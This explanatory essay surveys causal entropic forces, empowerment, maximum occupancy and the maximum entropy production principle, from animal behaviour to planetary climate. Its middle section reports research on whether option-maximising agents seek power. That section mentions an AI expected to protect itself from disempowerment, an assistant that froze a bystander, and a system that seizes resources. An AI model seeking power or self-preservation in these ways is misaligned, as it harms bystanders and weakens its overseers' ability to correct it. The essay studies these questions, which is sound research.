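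Enrique Canessa raised a different objection in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)* (Canessa, 2013). He wrote that Wissner-Gross and Freer's main relations had already appeared in his own simpler model from 2004, and he set the two groups of formulas side by side. They look alike because both define a force as temperature times the gradient of an entropy and then differentiate. But Canessa's entropy is defined over a system's states, and his formulas contain no time horizon. He also has an ordinary force that comes from changes in energy where Wissner-Gross and Freer have a random first push. The resemblance therefore does not independently support the idea that possible futures exert a force.

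### Path entropy as a modelling assumption

Researchers can also use path entropy to make predictions without assuming that it exerts a force. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (Mann and Garnett, 2014) does this for groups of people and animals. It treats the principle as a statement about our own ignorance. We assume maximum uncertainty about which of the available futures each member of the group will end up in. This makes the principle a form of maximum entropy inference, Jaynes's rule of reasoning.

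In their simplest example, eight individuals choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to only one, but nobody knows which is which. For each arrangement of the doors, Mann and Garnett assign each individual at random to one of the five final options, so each has a 4/5 chance of going through the door that leads to four. They then average over the two arrangements. All eight choose the same door about 17% of the time, compared with less than 1% if each had tossed a coin, even though no individual is trying to follow the others.

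For a more general set of futures, Mann and Garnett derive a rule for an individual who sees A others choose one option and B choose the other. The individual joins the first group with probability (A + 1)/(A + B + 2). If three have gone one way and one the other, the next individual follows the three with probability 2/3. They cite studies of insects, fish and humans that support rules of this kind, and other studies that found a stronger pull toward the majority.

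The fit with those studies is not evidence for a causal entropic force. The same formula, known as Laplace's rule of succession, follows from ordinary probability theory when someone starts with no idea of the odds and learns from past outcomes. Animals might follow such a rule because others' choices carry useful information. Mann and Garnett themselves see no clear reason for individual people or animals to want more entropy over their future paths.

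*Simulations of Pedestrian Flow and Lane Formation through Causal Entropy* (Ebmeier, 2017) used the force more directly, in a simulation of people walking in opposite directions along a channel. The simulated pedestrians sorted themselves into lanes, as real ones do. Each had a preferred speed and direction from the start, and the causal entropic force replaced the repulsion between people in an older model. Since the older model also produces lanes, the result shows that the force can replace a standard assumption about how people avoid each other, but not that pedestrians calculate path entropy.

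### A force that needs a forecast

Hornischer compares a sampled future path to a polymer, since both are chains of random steps, and describes the driven particle as if it had many polymers attached to it. But a real polymer can push against a wall only because it touches the wall, which a future path doesn't do. For a particle to respond now to a wall it might reach in ten seconds, something has to work out that the wall is in the way.

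Physicists sometimes explain motion by comparing whole paths. In quantum electrodynamics, which Ball mentions, the behaviour of light depends on a kind of sum over all its possible paths. But physicists can write the same theory as equations that go from one moment to the next, without using information about where the light will end up. Nobody has shown that the causal entropic force also follows from moment-to-moment laws.

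The object also doesn't go on to follow the paths used to calculate the force on it. In Hornischer's continuous simulations, the entropic force depends on the variety of the sampled paths, which wander under random noise. But in the equation for the driven particle, the entropic force replaces that noise.

Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that in practice, agents might estimate the force by sampling possible futures from learned models of their world. Such an agent uses its model to choose movements that increase a quantity over a given horizon, so causal path entropy serves as a planning objective, like the score a chess program is designed to maximise. In a 2013 discussion of the paper on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, a commenter argued that much of the intelligence would then lie in choosing which quantity to maximise. The commenter also distinguished this kind of seeking from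 the statistical drift of the second law.

Living things might still have acquired such an objective. Wissner-Gross and Freer propose that keeping many futures open could help an agent adapt to change and survive. This is plausible for an animal that avoids dead ends when a predator is near. But the explanation would then be natural selection acting on animals that can predict. An animal might also avoid a dead end simply because it fears being caught, and it might give up many options to get food or a mate. To support the proposal, researchers would need to find cases where path entropy predicts an animal's choices better than its more familiar needs do.

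## Do agents built to keep their options open seek power?

Engineers can give a machine a drive to keep its future options open, whether or not evolution gave animals one. In 2005, well before "Causal Entropic Forces" appeared, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure for this purpose called empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open, because it prepares them for more situations.

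### Actions as messages

Channel capacity is the largest amount of information that a noisy line can reliably carry. Empowerment is the capacity of the "line" that runs from an agent's actions, through the world, to its own sensors:

E = max [H(S) − H(S|A)]

Here A is an action, or a series of actions chosen in advance, and S is what the agent observes afterwards. H(S) is the entropy of the observation in bits, and H(S|A) is the entropy that remains once we know which action the agent took. The difference is the amount of information the observation contains about the action. Empowerment is the largest difference that any probability distribution over actions can produce, so it describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

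If every action has one certain result, H(S|A) is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. If an agent in the earlier corridor of five squares can choose to step left, step right or stay, and sees where it ends up, it can get from the middle to any of the five squares in two steps. Its empowerment there is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It can reach only three squares from an end square (1.58 bits) and four from the square next to the end (2 bits), so an agent that maximises empowerment would walk to the middle. In the 10 × 10 maze that Klyubin and colleagues used, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) in the most cramped squares to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares) in the best ones.

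### A lever and a die

An agent is in a room with a lever that has eight positions, each of which turns on a light of a different colour. The agent can produce any of the eight colours, so its empowerment is 3 bits. In a second room, the lever does nothing and an eight-sided die picks the colour. H(S) is still 3 bits, but knowing the lever's position doesn't help predict the colour, so H(S|A) is also 3 bits and the agent's empowerment is zero.

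Causal path entropy doesn't distinguish the two rooms, even though the agent in the second has no control over the colours. If we count only the colours and model the agent's pulls as random, the next colour has 3 bits of uncertainty in both rooms. If a worn lever works only half the time and the die determines the colour otherwise, all eight colours can still come up equally often, but empowerment falls to 0.78 bits.

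### What empowerment leaves out

An agent that maximises its own empowerment seeks power almost by definition, since it prefers situations where its actions can make more of a difference. It also avoids death without a separate rule. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, because the agent can no longer affect anything it senses.

But the measure counts only effects the agent can sense. Salge and colleagues describe an agent in an open grid with a box it can push. If the agent can see the box, its empowerment is highest close to the box, where it can choose the box's position as well as its own. If it can't see the box, its empowerment is the same on every square, even though it can still push the box. A politician who signed orders and never learned the results would have power in the ordinary sense but little empowerment.

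An agent can also reach a point where it has no more empowerment to gain. In a maze of 100 squares with a horizon of 100 steps, it could get from any square to any other. Its empowerment would be log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, on every square, so it would have no reason to move. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". How much control an agent seeks thus depends on its horizon and sensors, which its designer chooses. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, a 2026 paper on several agents at once, makes the choice of sensors explicit by including a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future the agent seeks to control.

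An agent can seek control without reducing that of other agents, depending on the environment they share. Salge and colleagues summarise work by Philippe Capdepuy on agents that share an environment, each maximising its own empowerment. In some environments one agent could gain empowerment only if another lost some, while in others selfish maximisation left everyone with high empowerment. In one simulation, agents could sense only how many others lay in each direction, so an agent on its own had nothing to observe, while one in a dense crowd couldn't move. The population evolved structures that balanced having others to sense with having room to move.

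### Filling the space of possible paths

The maximum occupancy principle drops the requirement that actions have predictable effects. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, later published in *Nature Communications*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to move through as wide a variety of actions and states as possible, and that rewards such as food are only a means to this. The agent maximises the average of

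Σ γᵗ [α H(A|s) + β H(S′|s, a)]

over its future. At each time step t, the first term measures how varied the agent's own actions are in its current state s. The second measures how unpredictable the next state S′ is after action a. The weights α and β set how much each counts, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes the distant future count less.

The formula has no term for survival, but a dead agent has only one "action" left and earns no reward from then on. Suppose an agent moves freely in nine ways and has γ = 0.99. With α = 1 and β = 0, it earns ln 9, or about 2.2, per step, and its whole future is worth about 220. It would forgo about 21 of that if it took ten steps straight toward food, with no variety. It goes to the food because it would lose nearly all of the 220 if it starved.

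Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms, each with a food source in one corner. Every step used a unit of energy. The occupancy agent stored enough energy to explore all four rooms, and when its energy ran low, it headed for food with almost no randomness. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time beside one food source, even though the researchers had added enough random moves to match the occupancy agent's survival. A third agent, which moved entirely at random, soon starved.

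In another test, a mouse following the occupancy principle had to reach food while a cat chased it. The mouse often drew the cat around an obstacle and then ran for the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time. The occupancy principle also led a cart to swing its pole from side to side, and a simulated four-legged robot to walk and jump without instructions. By contrast, an agent maximising empowerment held the pole close to upright, where small pushes have large and predictable effects.

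These agents acquired a resource because it helped them do something else, which is the pattern the instrumental convergence thesis describes. But their energy stores had a fixed maximum, so the experiments can't show whether such an agent would keep accumulating resources if it could.

The two rooms with levers show what the objective rewards. The table gives the one-step score, in bits, for an agent that moves the lever at random.

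| Quantity | Lever works | Die decides |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours | 3 | 3 |
| Empowerment | 3 | 0 |
| Occupancy, actions only (α = 1, β = 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Occupancy, actions and results (α = β = 1) | 3 | 6 |

An occupancy agent that counts only its actions is as happy with a broken lever as with a working one. If it counts results too, it prefers the die. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found a similar preference when they made the result of every move in one of the four rooms random. The larger β was, the more time the agent spent there. More far-sighted agents stayed away, because they couldn't count on getting food in a room where their moves had random effects. So these agents sought control when it helped them stay alive and could otherwise prefer chance. (Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative β would give something closer to empowerment. With β = −1, the two rooms would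 score 3 and 0.)

The test most relevant to power over others involved a pet that moved at random and a fence. The agent could walk through the fence and could open or close it with a lever, but the pet could not cross it when it was closed. When only the agent's own actions counted, it left the fence open about half the time, and the pet stayed mostly on one side. When the unpredictability of the next state counted equally, the agent kept the fence open almost all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, since the agent gives up some use of the lever. But the agent values the pet's unpredictability, so any randomly drifting object would have served it equally well, and a pet that moved predictably would have given it no such reason to open the fence.

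*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) has since extended the principle to agents that can't observe everything and must act on beliefs. These agents also switched between looking for food and exploring, depending on their energy and beliefs.

### Avoiding surprise

The free energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts from nearly the opposite idea, that an agent acts to avoid surprising states. The surprise of a state is −ln p, where p is the probability of that state under the agent's own model. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate directly, so the agent minimises an upper limit on it called variational free energy. It is a statistical quantity, although it has the same form as the free energy of physics.

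A well-known objection is that such an agent should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising would ever happen. Defenders reply that surprise is measured against a model that reflects what kind of creature the agent is. If an animal's model gives a probability of 99% to being fed and 1% to starving, then starving has a surprise of 4.6 and being fed only 0.01. A hungry animal would therefore soon find the dark room very surprising.

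This answers the objection, but the model's probabilities now act as preferences, and the principle alone doesn't determine what they should be. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world with an endless, discounted future, one standard version of the agent behaves exactly like an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive. Whether it would also seek power depends on which states have high probability in its model.

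### Entropy as the source of motivation

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, tries to unify these objectives and ground them in physics. He describes motivation in living things as entropy maximisation under constraints. An organism's structure supplies the constraints and the tendency toward entropy supplies the movement, much as a stack of logs shapes a fire without making it burn. Kiefer presents empowerment, causal entropic forces, maximum occupancy and the free energy principle as versions of this idea.

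The essay is mainly about whether an artificial system could truly share human values, which Kiefer calls deep alignment. Kiefer argues that today's digital systems can't, because they have no motivation of their own. A digital computer works only if random fluctuations in its transistors don't affect the result, whereas in a living brain such fluctuations help produce beliefs and desires. Kiefer therefore doubts that these systems will spontaneously become successful schemers. Kiefer also denies that self-preservation at any cost is the essence of agency, since a tendency toward entropy is a tendency toward change, including the eventual loss of one's own form.

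"Entropy maximisation under constraints" can describe almost any behaviour. If someone eats porridge on 90% of mornings and toast on the rest, their breakfasts have the highest entropy possible under the constraint that they eat porridge 90% of the time, but only the constraint explains why they usually eat porridge. A hermit and a conqueror could both maximise entropy under suitable constraints, so the principle alone doesn't predict whether an agent will seek power.

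A lack of motivation in Kiefer's sense doesn't make a machine harmless either. The simulated mouse outmanoeuvred the cat while running on an ordinary digital computer. Kiefer accepts a version of this point, saying that a system trained to predict its inputs could learn to take control of resources so that it received only predictable inputs. Kiefer also admits that plankton are deeply aligned with human beings by the essay's standard.

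### Giving the options to someone else

Wissner-Gross suggested that machines could maximise humanity's freedom of action instead of their own. Several research groups have tried something similar with empowerment. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a language model to help programmers without being told what they wanted to write. The model learned from existing programs to fill in code while the next part was easy to predict and then stop, leaving the real decisions to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31% more often. Predictability is only a rough stand-in for empowerment, so the study mainly supports designing assistants to stop at the right point.

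Ellis and colleagues also mention a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, who measured the empowerment of language-model agents themselves and found that it correlated closely with how well the agents did their tasks. We would expect this of any skilled agent, so it isn't evidence that the agents were trying to gain control.

Empowering one person can take options away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. One kind of assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three steps. Another tried to work out the user's goal and help with it. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than it would have had with a randomly acting assistant. The table shows how often this happened, with 100 layouts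 in each row.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Figures near 50% are hard to interpret because, if any drop counts, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would come out below the random one about half the time. The 96% for the assistant with an ordinary goal is much stronger evidence. That assistant froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise, whereas the option-maximising assistant already expected the bystander to move at random and had less reason to stop it. In this case, at least, maximising options led to less control over a third party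 than pursuing a goal did.

Yang and colleagues also added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

Even for one person, more empowerment may not mean more of what they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give the example of a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can either let the person reach the goals or block them and offer a board of seven switches that have no effect on the goals. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512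 possible histories, or 9 bits. If the robot allows the goals instead, the person can reach one of the four at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore offer the board and block every goal.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) avoid this in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* by measuring power through goals. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, giving less credit for later success. They then square these probabilities, add them up and take the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes gets 1 bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, gets 0 bits, because each outcome has a probability of one half and the four squares add up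 to 1.

Their formula for a whole population gives most weight to the people with the least power. In its simplest form, two people with 3 bits of power each get a combined score of 2, while one person with 6 bits and another with none get a combined score of about 0. Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI maximising this score over time would follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They also expect it to protect itself from harm and disempowerment, presumably because a disabled machine can't empower anyone. So an AI may have a reason to keep some power even if its objective is entirely about human power.

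### Physics or design?

All of these agents obeyed the second law, whether they opened the fence or left it closed half the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues changed that behaviour by changing β, and adding a box to an agent's sensors changed where it preferred to stand. Neither change was related to how fast the computer produced entropy. The agents sought control when their objective rewarded it or rewarded something else that control helped them achieve.

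Designers also decide which outcomes count as losses for an agent. *Fractal AI* (Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester, 2018) bases a planning program on causal entropic forces but adds a reward that drops to zero in "dead" states, such as having a flat battery. Users can multiply this reward by others, such as one for a large bank balance. If a program seeks money because of such a reward, its behavior reflects the choice of the person who added it.

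For living things, the objective would have to come from somewhere else. Salge and colleagues suggest that natural selection may have produced organisms that behave as if they maximised empowerment when they have no more specific goal, though they say the evidence is not yet conclusive. They also consider whether physics could lead to something similar. The maximum entropy production principle would give rise to causal entropic forces, which would in turn give rise to a simpler forerunner of empowerment. But this depends on deriving the principle from more basic laws, and in 2013 they judged that attempts to do so had failed.

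## What does the principle of maximum entropy production say, and where has it worked?

Wissner-Gross and Freer started their derivation from the maximum entropy production principle, and Salge and colleagues considered a route from the same principle to empowerment. But several different principles share this name. In *Classification and discussion of macroscopic entropy production principles*, Bruers sorts the main proposals about entropy production into seven principles, four of which involve a maximum. They differ in what they allow to vary, what they hold fixed and what they predict, so a success for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

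### Flows and forces

Physicists write entropy production as a sum of flows, each multiplied by the force behind it:

entropy production = J₁X₁ + J₂X₂ + …

J is a flow, such as an electric current or the heat passing each second. X is a "thermodynamic force", which measures how far conditions are from balance. For heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one, the force is 1/T_cold − 1/T_hot. In the metal bar from earlier, the flow was 100 joules per second and the force was 1/300 − 1/400, or about 0.00083 per kelvin. Multiplying them gives the same 0.08 joules per kelvin each second as before. For a current through a resistor, the force is the voltage divided by the temperature, so the entropy production is the heat the resistor gives off each second divided by its temperature.

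We also need to know how the flows depend on the forces. Close to equilibrium, the flows are proportional to the forces, as in Ohm's law, where doubling the voltage doubles the current. Farther from equilibrium, they may not be. A layer of fluid heated from below begins to churn once the temperature difference is large enough, and the heat flow then rises faster than the temperature difference.

### How a minimum and a maximum can both hold

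Prigogine's minimum entropy production principle applies close to equilibrium. If we fix some of the forces or flows in a system, the rest settle at the values that minimize entropy production.

Suppose a current of 3 amperes divides between two parallel resistors, of 1 ohm and 2 ohms, at the same temperature. A resistor of R ohms carrying I amperes gives off RI² watts of heat. If J amperes pass through the 1-ohm resistor, the total heat is J² + 2(3 − J)² watts, or 6 + 3(J − 2)².

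| Current through 1 ohm (amperes) | Current through 2 ohms (amperes) | Total heat (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 18 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 |

The current actually splits into 2 amps and 1 amp, because only that split puts the same voltage (2 volts) across both resistors. This split also gives off the least heat. At 300 kelvin, its 6 watts of heat produce 0.02 joules per kelvin of entropy each second.

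The principle holds only if the resistances stay constant whatever the current, the resistors are at nearly the same temperature, and the system has only one steady state. Even then there are exceptions. Bruers notes that the physicist Rolf Landauer showed the principle fails for a circuit as simple as a resistor in series with a coil.

Now suppose we connect the same two resistors to a 2-volt battery. This time the voltage is fixed and the total current can vary. We consider every pair of currents for which the power from the battery equals the heat the resistors give off:

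2(J₁ + J₂) = J₁² + 2J₂²

If only the 1-ohm resistor carries a current, the heat is 4 watts. If both carry the same current, it is 5.33 watts. The highest value is 6 watts, when the currents are 2 and 1 amperes, as before. This state therefore has the lowest entropy production among one set of alternatives and the highest among another. Bruers concludes that the two principles don't contradict each other, but considers the minimum principle stronger. The circuit can pass through the alternatives in the minimum version on its way to the steady state, whereas those in the maximum version are mostly fictitious.

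How we drive the system also matters. In a comment reproduced by nLab, a wiki on mathematics and physics, David Lyon described experiments in which metal balls roll about in a thick fluid under high voltage. The balls always move so that the electrical resistance falls. Suppose it falls from 2 ohms to 1. With a fixed current of 2 amperes, the heat produced falls from 8 watts to 4, but with a fixed voltage of 2 volts, it rises from 2 watts to 4. The power supply therefore determines whether the same behavior raises or lowers entropy production. According to Lyon, convection cells similarly increase the heat flow when the temperature difference is fixed, and reduce the temperature difference when the heat flow is fixed.

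### Versions of the maximum principle

Hans Ziegler's principle predicts the law that connects flows to forces. We fix the forces, and must already know how much heat any combination of flows would dissipate. Among the flows whose dissipation matches the power supplied, the principle then picks those that dissipate the most. The battery calculation, for example, started from 2 volts and the dissipation formula J₁² + 2J₂² and arrived at Ohm's law for each resistor. In *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, Bruers (2007) limits the principle to systems close to equilibrium, apart from a few special cases. But in their 2006 review, which Wissner-Gross and Freer cite, Martyushev and Seleznev wrote that it can serve as the basis for thermodynamics both near equilibrium and far from it, with Prigogine's principle as a narrow special case (quoted on nLab).

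Another version applies to systems with several possible steady states, such as the heated layer of fluid. It predicts that the state that produces the most entropy is the most stable. Unlike Ziegler's principle, which adjusts a quantity continuously, this version compares a few separate states. Bruers constructed a circuit model in which the prediction fails.

The climate scientist Garth Paltridge used a version of the principle to work out an unknown quantity. Suppose a 2-volt battery and a 1-ohm resistor are in series with a second resistor of unknown size. If the unknown resistance is very small, it has hardly any voltage across it, and if it is very large, hardly any current flows. The unknown resistor gives off the most heat, 1 watt, when it is also 1 ohm. Electrical engineers call this the maximum power theorem and use it to match a device to its power source. Paltridge's version predicts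 that some natural systems reach this match on their own. It maximises only the entropy production in the unknown part. Maximising the total for the whole circuit would instead give a resistance of zero, with 4 watts given off in all.

Rod Swenson proposed the broadest version as a law of nature. It holds that a system takes whichever available path, or combination of paths, increases entropy fastest under the given constraints. *The second law of thermodynamics and the global climate system* (Ozawa, Ohmura and colleagues, 2003) mentions a similar conjecture that Sawada published in 1981.

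| Principle | What varies | What is fixed | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prigogine's minimum principle | The free flows or forces | The other flows or forces, and the resistances | The steady state close to equilibrium |
| Ziegler's principle | The flows | The forces, and the formula for dissipation | The law connecting flows to forces |
| Selection among steady states | Which steady state occurs | The driving force, such as a temperature difference | The most stable state |
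| Paltridge's principle | An unknown flow | The known flows, and the balance of energy | The size of the unknown flow |
| Swenson's "law" | The path a system takes over time | The constraints on the system | The direction of change |

Swenson's version is the closest to a physical drive toward power, but its predictions depend on which paths count as available. Suppose a charged battery lies on a table next to a loose wire. If the path through the wire counts as available, the law is false, because the battery stays charged. If the path becomes available only when the wire touches both terminals, the law doesn't predict whether that will happen, so it doesn't predict that a system will seek resources by going and getting the wire.

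### A planet in two boxes

Paltridge's version has the most detailed evidence behind it, nearly all of it about climate. The tropics absorb more sunlight than the poles, and winds and ocean currents carry some of the extra heat toward the poles. A simple model treats the planet as a warm box and a cold box of equal area, with heat F flowing between them. The entropy production is

F(1/T_cold − 1/T_warm)

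Entropy production is zero when F is zero and when F is large enough to bring the two boxes to the same temperature, so its maximum lies in between.

Lorenz (2025), in *The Lucky Engine*, gives figures for Earth. The warm box absorbs about 300 watts of sunlight per square metre and the cold box about 170. Each loses 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ T⁴ watts per square metre to space. The model ignores the greenhouse effect, so its temperatures are lower than those at Earth's surface. For each value of F, the balance between incoming and outgoing energy determines both temperatures.

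| Heat flow F (W/m²) | Warm box (K) | Cold box (K) | Entropy production (mW/K per m² of one box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 234 | 0 |
| 10 | 267 | 237 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 265 | 241 | 7.7 |
| 32 | 262 | 244 | 8.9 |
| 45 | 259 | 248 | 7.6 |
| 65 | 254 | 254 | 0 |

The temperature difference shrinks almost linearly as F increases, so entropy production is roughly proportional to F(65 − F). It therefore peaks at about half the greatest possible flow, where the temperature difference is also about half its value at zero flow.

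Two boxes of equal area in each hemisphere meet at a latitude of 30 degrees. A flow of 32 watts per square metre would carry about 4 petawatts (4 × 10¹⁵ watts) across that line in each hemisphere. Satellite data suggest the real figure is between 5 and 6 petawatts, so the model is too low by about a quarter, which is a respectable result for such a simple model. But entropy production varies little near its maximum. Any flow between about 20 and 45 watts per square metre gives at least 85% of the maximum, so we would learn little from finding that Earth is "near the maximum". Comparing predicted flows or temperatures with observed ones is a better test.

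### Earth, Mars and Titan

Paltridge's own model, from 1975, was more detailed. He divided the globe into ten boxes, each with three main unknowns: temperature, cloud cover and the heat moving toward the poles. He had only two energy-balance equations per box, so he needed another rule, which Lorenz says he found more or less by trial and error. Ozawa and colleagues show that when he maximised the entropy production of the heat flow between latitudes, the model closely reproduced the observed pattern of all three quantities. In 1978 he got a reasonable match using a map of 400 boxes, although this version also assumed that vertical convection carries as much heat as possible.

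Later researchers reached similar results with other models. *Present and Last Glacial Maximum climates as states of maximum entropy production* (Herbert, 2011) combined the principle with a calculation of how radiation passes through the atmosphere, and added no other assumptions. The results agreed reasonably well with a full climate simulation for both the pre-industrial climate and the last ice age. This was a comparison between two models, but the simple one used very little data and ran much faster. *A simplified climate model and maximum entropy production* (2020) proves that the solution of one such model is a maximum, but the proof does not explain why a real climate should follow the model.

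The results for other worlds attracted more attention, because matching one planet could be a coincidence. Conventional estimates assume that a thicker atmosphere carries heat more effectively, but *Titan, Mars and Earth* (Lorenz, Lunine and colleagues, 2001) found that this assumption fails by orders of magnitude for Mars and for Saturn's moon Titan. Titan is small, turns slowly and has an atmosphere denser than Earth's. *Latitudinal Temperature Contrasts on Titan and the Principle of Maximum Entropy Production* (Lorenz, Lunine and colleagues, 2000) gave the conventional estimate of the temperature difference between Titan's low and high latitudes as about 0.01 kelvin, whereas measurements from Voyager 1 suggested about 3 kelvin.

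We can calculate the principle's predictions from the planetary data in Jupp and Cox's *MEP and planetary climates*. Halving the temperature difference each world would have without heat flow gives about 16 kelvin for Earth, 14 for Mars and 5.5 for Titan. The prediction for Titan is nearly twice the measured value, but the conventional estimate was too low by a factor of 300. Earlier models of Mars assumed that its thin air moves heat much less effectively than the principle predicts. But carbon dioxide also releases heat when it freezes onto the poles during the polar night. Ozawa and colleagues report that including this heat brings the total close to the prediction.

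Venus fits less well. The same calculation with Jupp and Cox's data gives a temperature difference of 43 kelvin between the equator and the poles, but the surface of Venus is almost equally hot at both. The two-box model may be at fault, since little sunlight reaches the ground there. Mercury can't reach the maximum because its atmosphere is too thin to carry the heat, even if its winds blew at the speed of sound.

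The climate results also concern only a small part of a planet's entropy production. In Ozawa and colleagues' budget for Earth, more than 90% comes from absorbing sunlight and only about 5% from turbulent motion. The heat flow between latitudes in the two-box model accounts for about 0.5% of the budget's total. The physicist Christopher Essex raised this objection in 1984. Ozawa and colleagues reply that the amount of sunlight absorbed depends on how much arrives, whereas winds can strengthen or weaken in response to the temperature differences they create. They therefore expect a maximum only in the turbulent part. This distinction is reasonable, but it means the evidence does not support a general tendency for Earth to produce entropy as fast as it can. A darker planet would absorb more sunlight and produce more entropy.

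### Convection, crystals and living things

Proponents also point to laboratory convection. In a fluid layer with fixed temperatures at the top and bottom, maximum entropy production means maximum heat flow. In 1954 Willem Malkus proposed that turbulent convection carries as much heat as it can. Most of the temperature change occurs in thin layers next to the top and bottom plates, and thinner layers let more heat through. But a layer can't be thicker than a certain limit without starting to churn itself, and Malkus's idea was that the layers become as thin as this limit on stability allows. The resulting formula for the heat flow, relative to plain conduction, is

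(Ra/1708)^(1/3)

Ra is the Rayleigh number, which measures how strongly the heating drives the fluid, and convection begins when it reaches 1,708. At a thousand times that value, convection should carry ten times as much heat as conduction would. Ozawa and colleagues found good agreement with experiments over a wide range, though they note the formula may fail when Ra is very large. The agreement supports Malkus's idea about heat flow, but it doesn't establish whether entropy production is the quantity that matters, because heat flow and entropy production rise together when the temperatures are fixed.

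Ozawa and colleagues also apply the principle to Earth's interior. If heat escaped only by conduction, the centre would be about 48,000 kelvin, and if the rock churned freely, it would be close to 300. Choosing the rate of convection that maximises entropy production gives 5,600 kelvin, within the range of 4,400 to 7,000 from standard models. Unlike those models, this calculation doesn't require estimates of how easily hot rock flows.

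Researchers have used the principle to predict which shape a growing crystal will take when several steady patterns are possible. Others have applied it to ecosystems, including those in sea-floor sediment, where Bruers described the support as rough indications. He was unsure whether work extending Lotka's maximum power principle to ecosystems concerns maximum entropy production at all.

Bruers also describes the principle's use for ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule cells use as fuel. Researchers estimated an unknown reaction rate by maximising the entropy production of that one step, much as Paltridge had done for winds. Even a perfect match would be hard to interpret, because natural selection has had billions of years to adjust the enzyme. The atmosphere is better evidence for a purely physical tendency, because natural selection did not shape it.

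Martyushev (2021), in *Maximum entropy production principle*, makes the broadest recent case for the principle. The review calls it "extremely effective" for many problems away from equilibrium, and emphasises that scientists in different fields of physics proposed it repeatedly and independently in the mid-20th century. It focuses especially on sudden changes from one pattern of behaviour to another, such as the onset of convection, and also discusses the laws of evolution, the definition of life and the principle's limitations. The independent proposals are weaker evidence than they would be if they had all been for the same principle. Ziegler's principle concerns the law connecting flows to forces, while Paltridge's concerns the size of an unknown flow when that law is missing. Bruers concludes that they are different principles and that Paltridge's remained an unproven hypothesis.

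### Where did the rotation go?

The two-box calculation uses the sunlight each box absorbs and how readily it loses heat. It leaves out the planet's rotation, the density of its air and the roughness of its ground, all of which affect how winds carry heat. Rotation, for example, deflects winds blowing between the equator and the poles toward the east or west. Clive Rodgers raised this objection to Paltridge's work in 1976, and Richard Goody raised it again in 2007.

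Jupp and Cox responded by adding winds, friction and rotation to the two-box model. For each world, they calculated a number that measures how much heat the atmosphere can move, and the threshold this number must exceed for the atmosphere to reach maximum entropy production. The threshold is higher for planets that rotate quickly. Earth's number is 233, against a threshold of about 18, and the numbers for Titan and Venus are thousands of times their thresholds. Mars is barely above its threshold, with 12.8 against about 12.6. Since all four atmospheres can carry the required heat, the maximum is the same as it would be without rotation. Jupp and Cox attribute this to chance and predict that the simple calculation will fail for some planets around other stars.

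This explains how the simple model could give the right answer, but not why an atmosphere would settle at the maximum when it could carry more heat or less. Jupp and Cox treated surface friction as adjustable and chose the values that maximised entropy production, which for Earth were drag coefficients of about 0.002 and 30. Axel Kleidon and colleagues had found in a full simulation that entropy production was highest at the realistic friction, which Jupp and Cox take to be a coefficient of order 0.1. In Jupp and Cox's model, however, entropy production has a local minimum close to that value.

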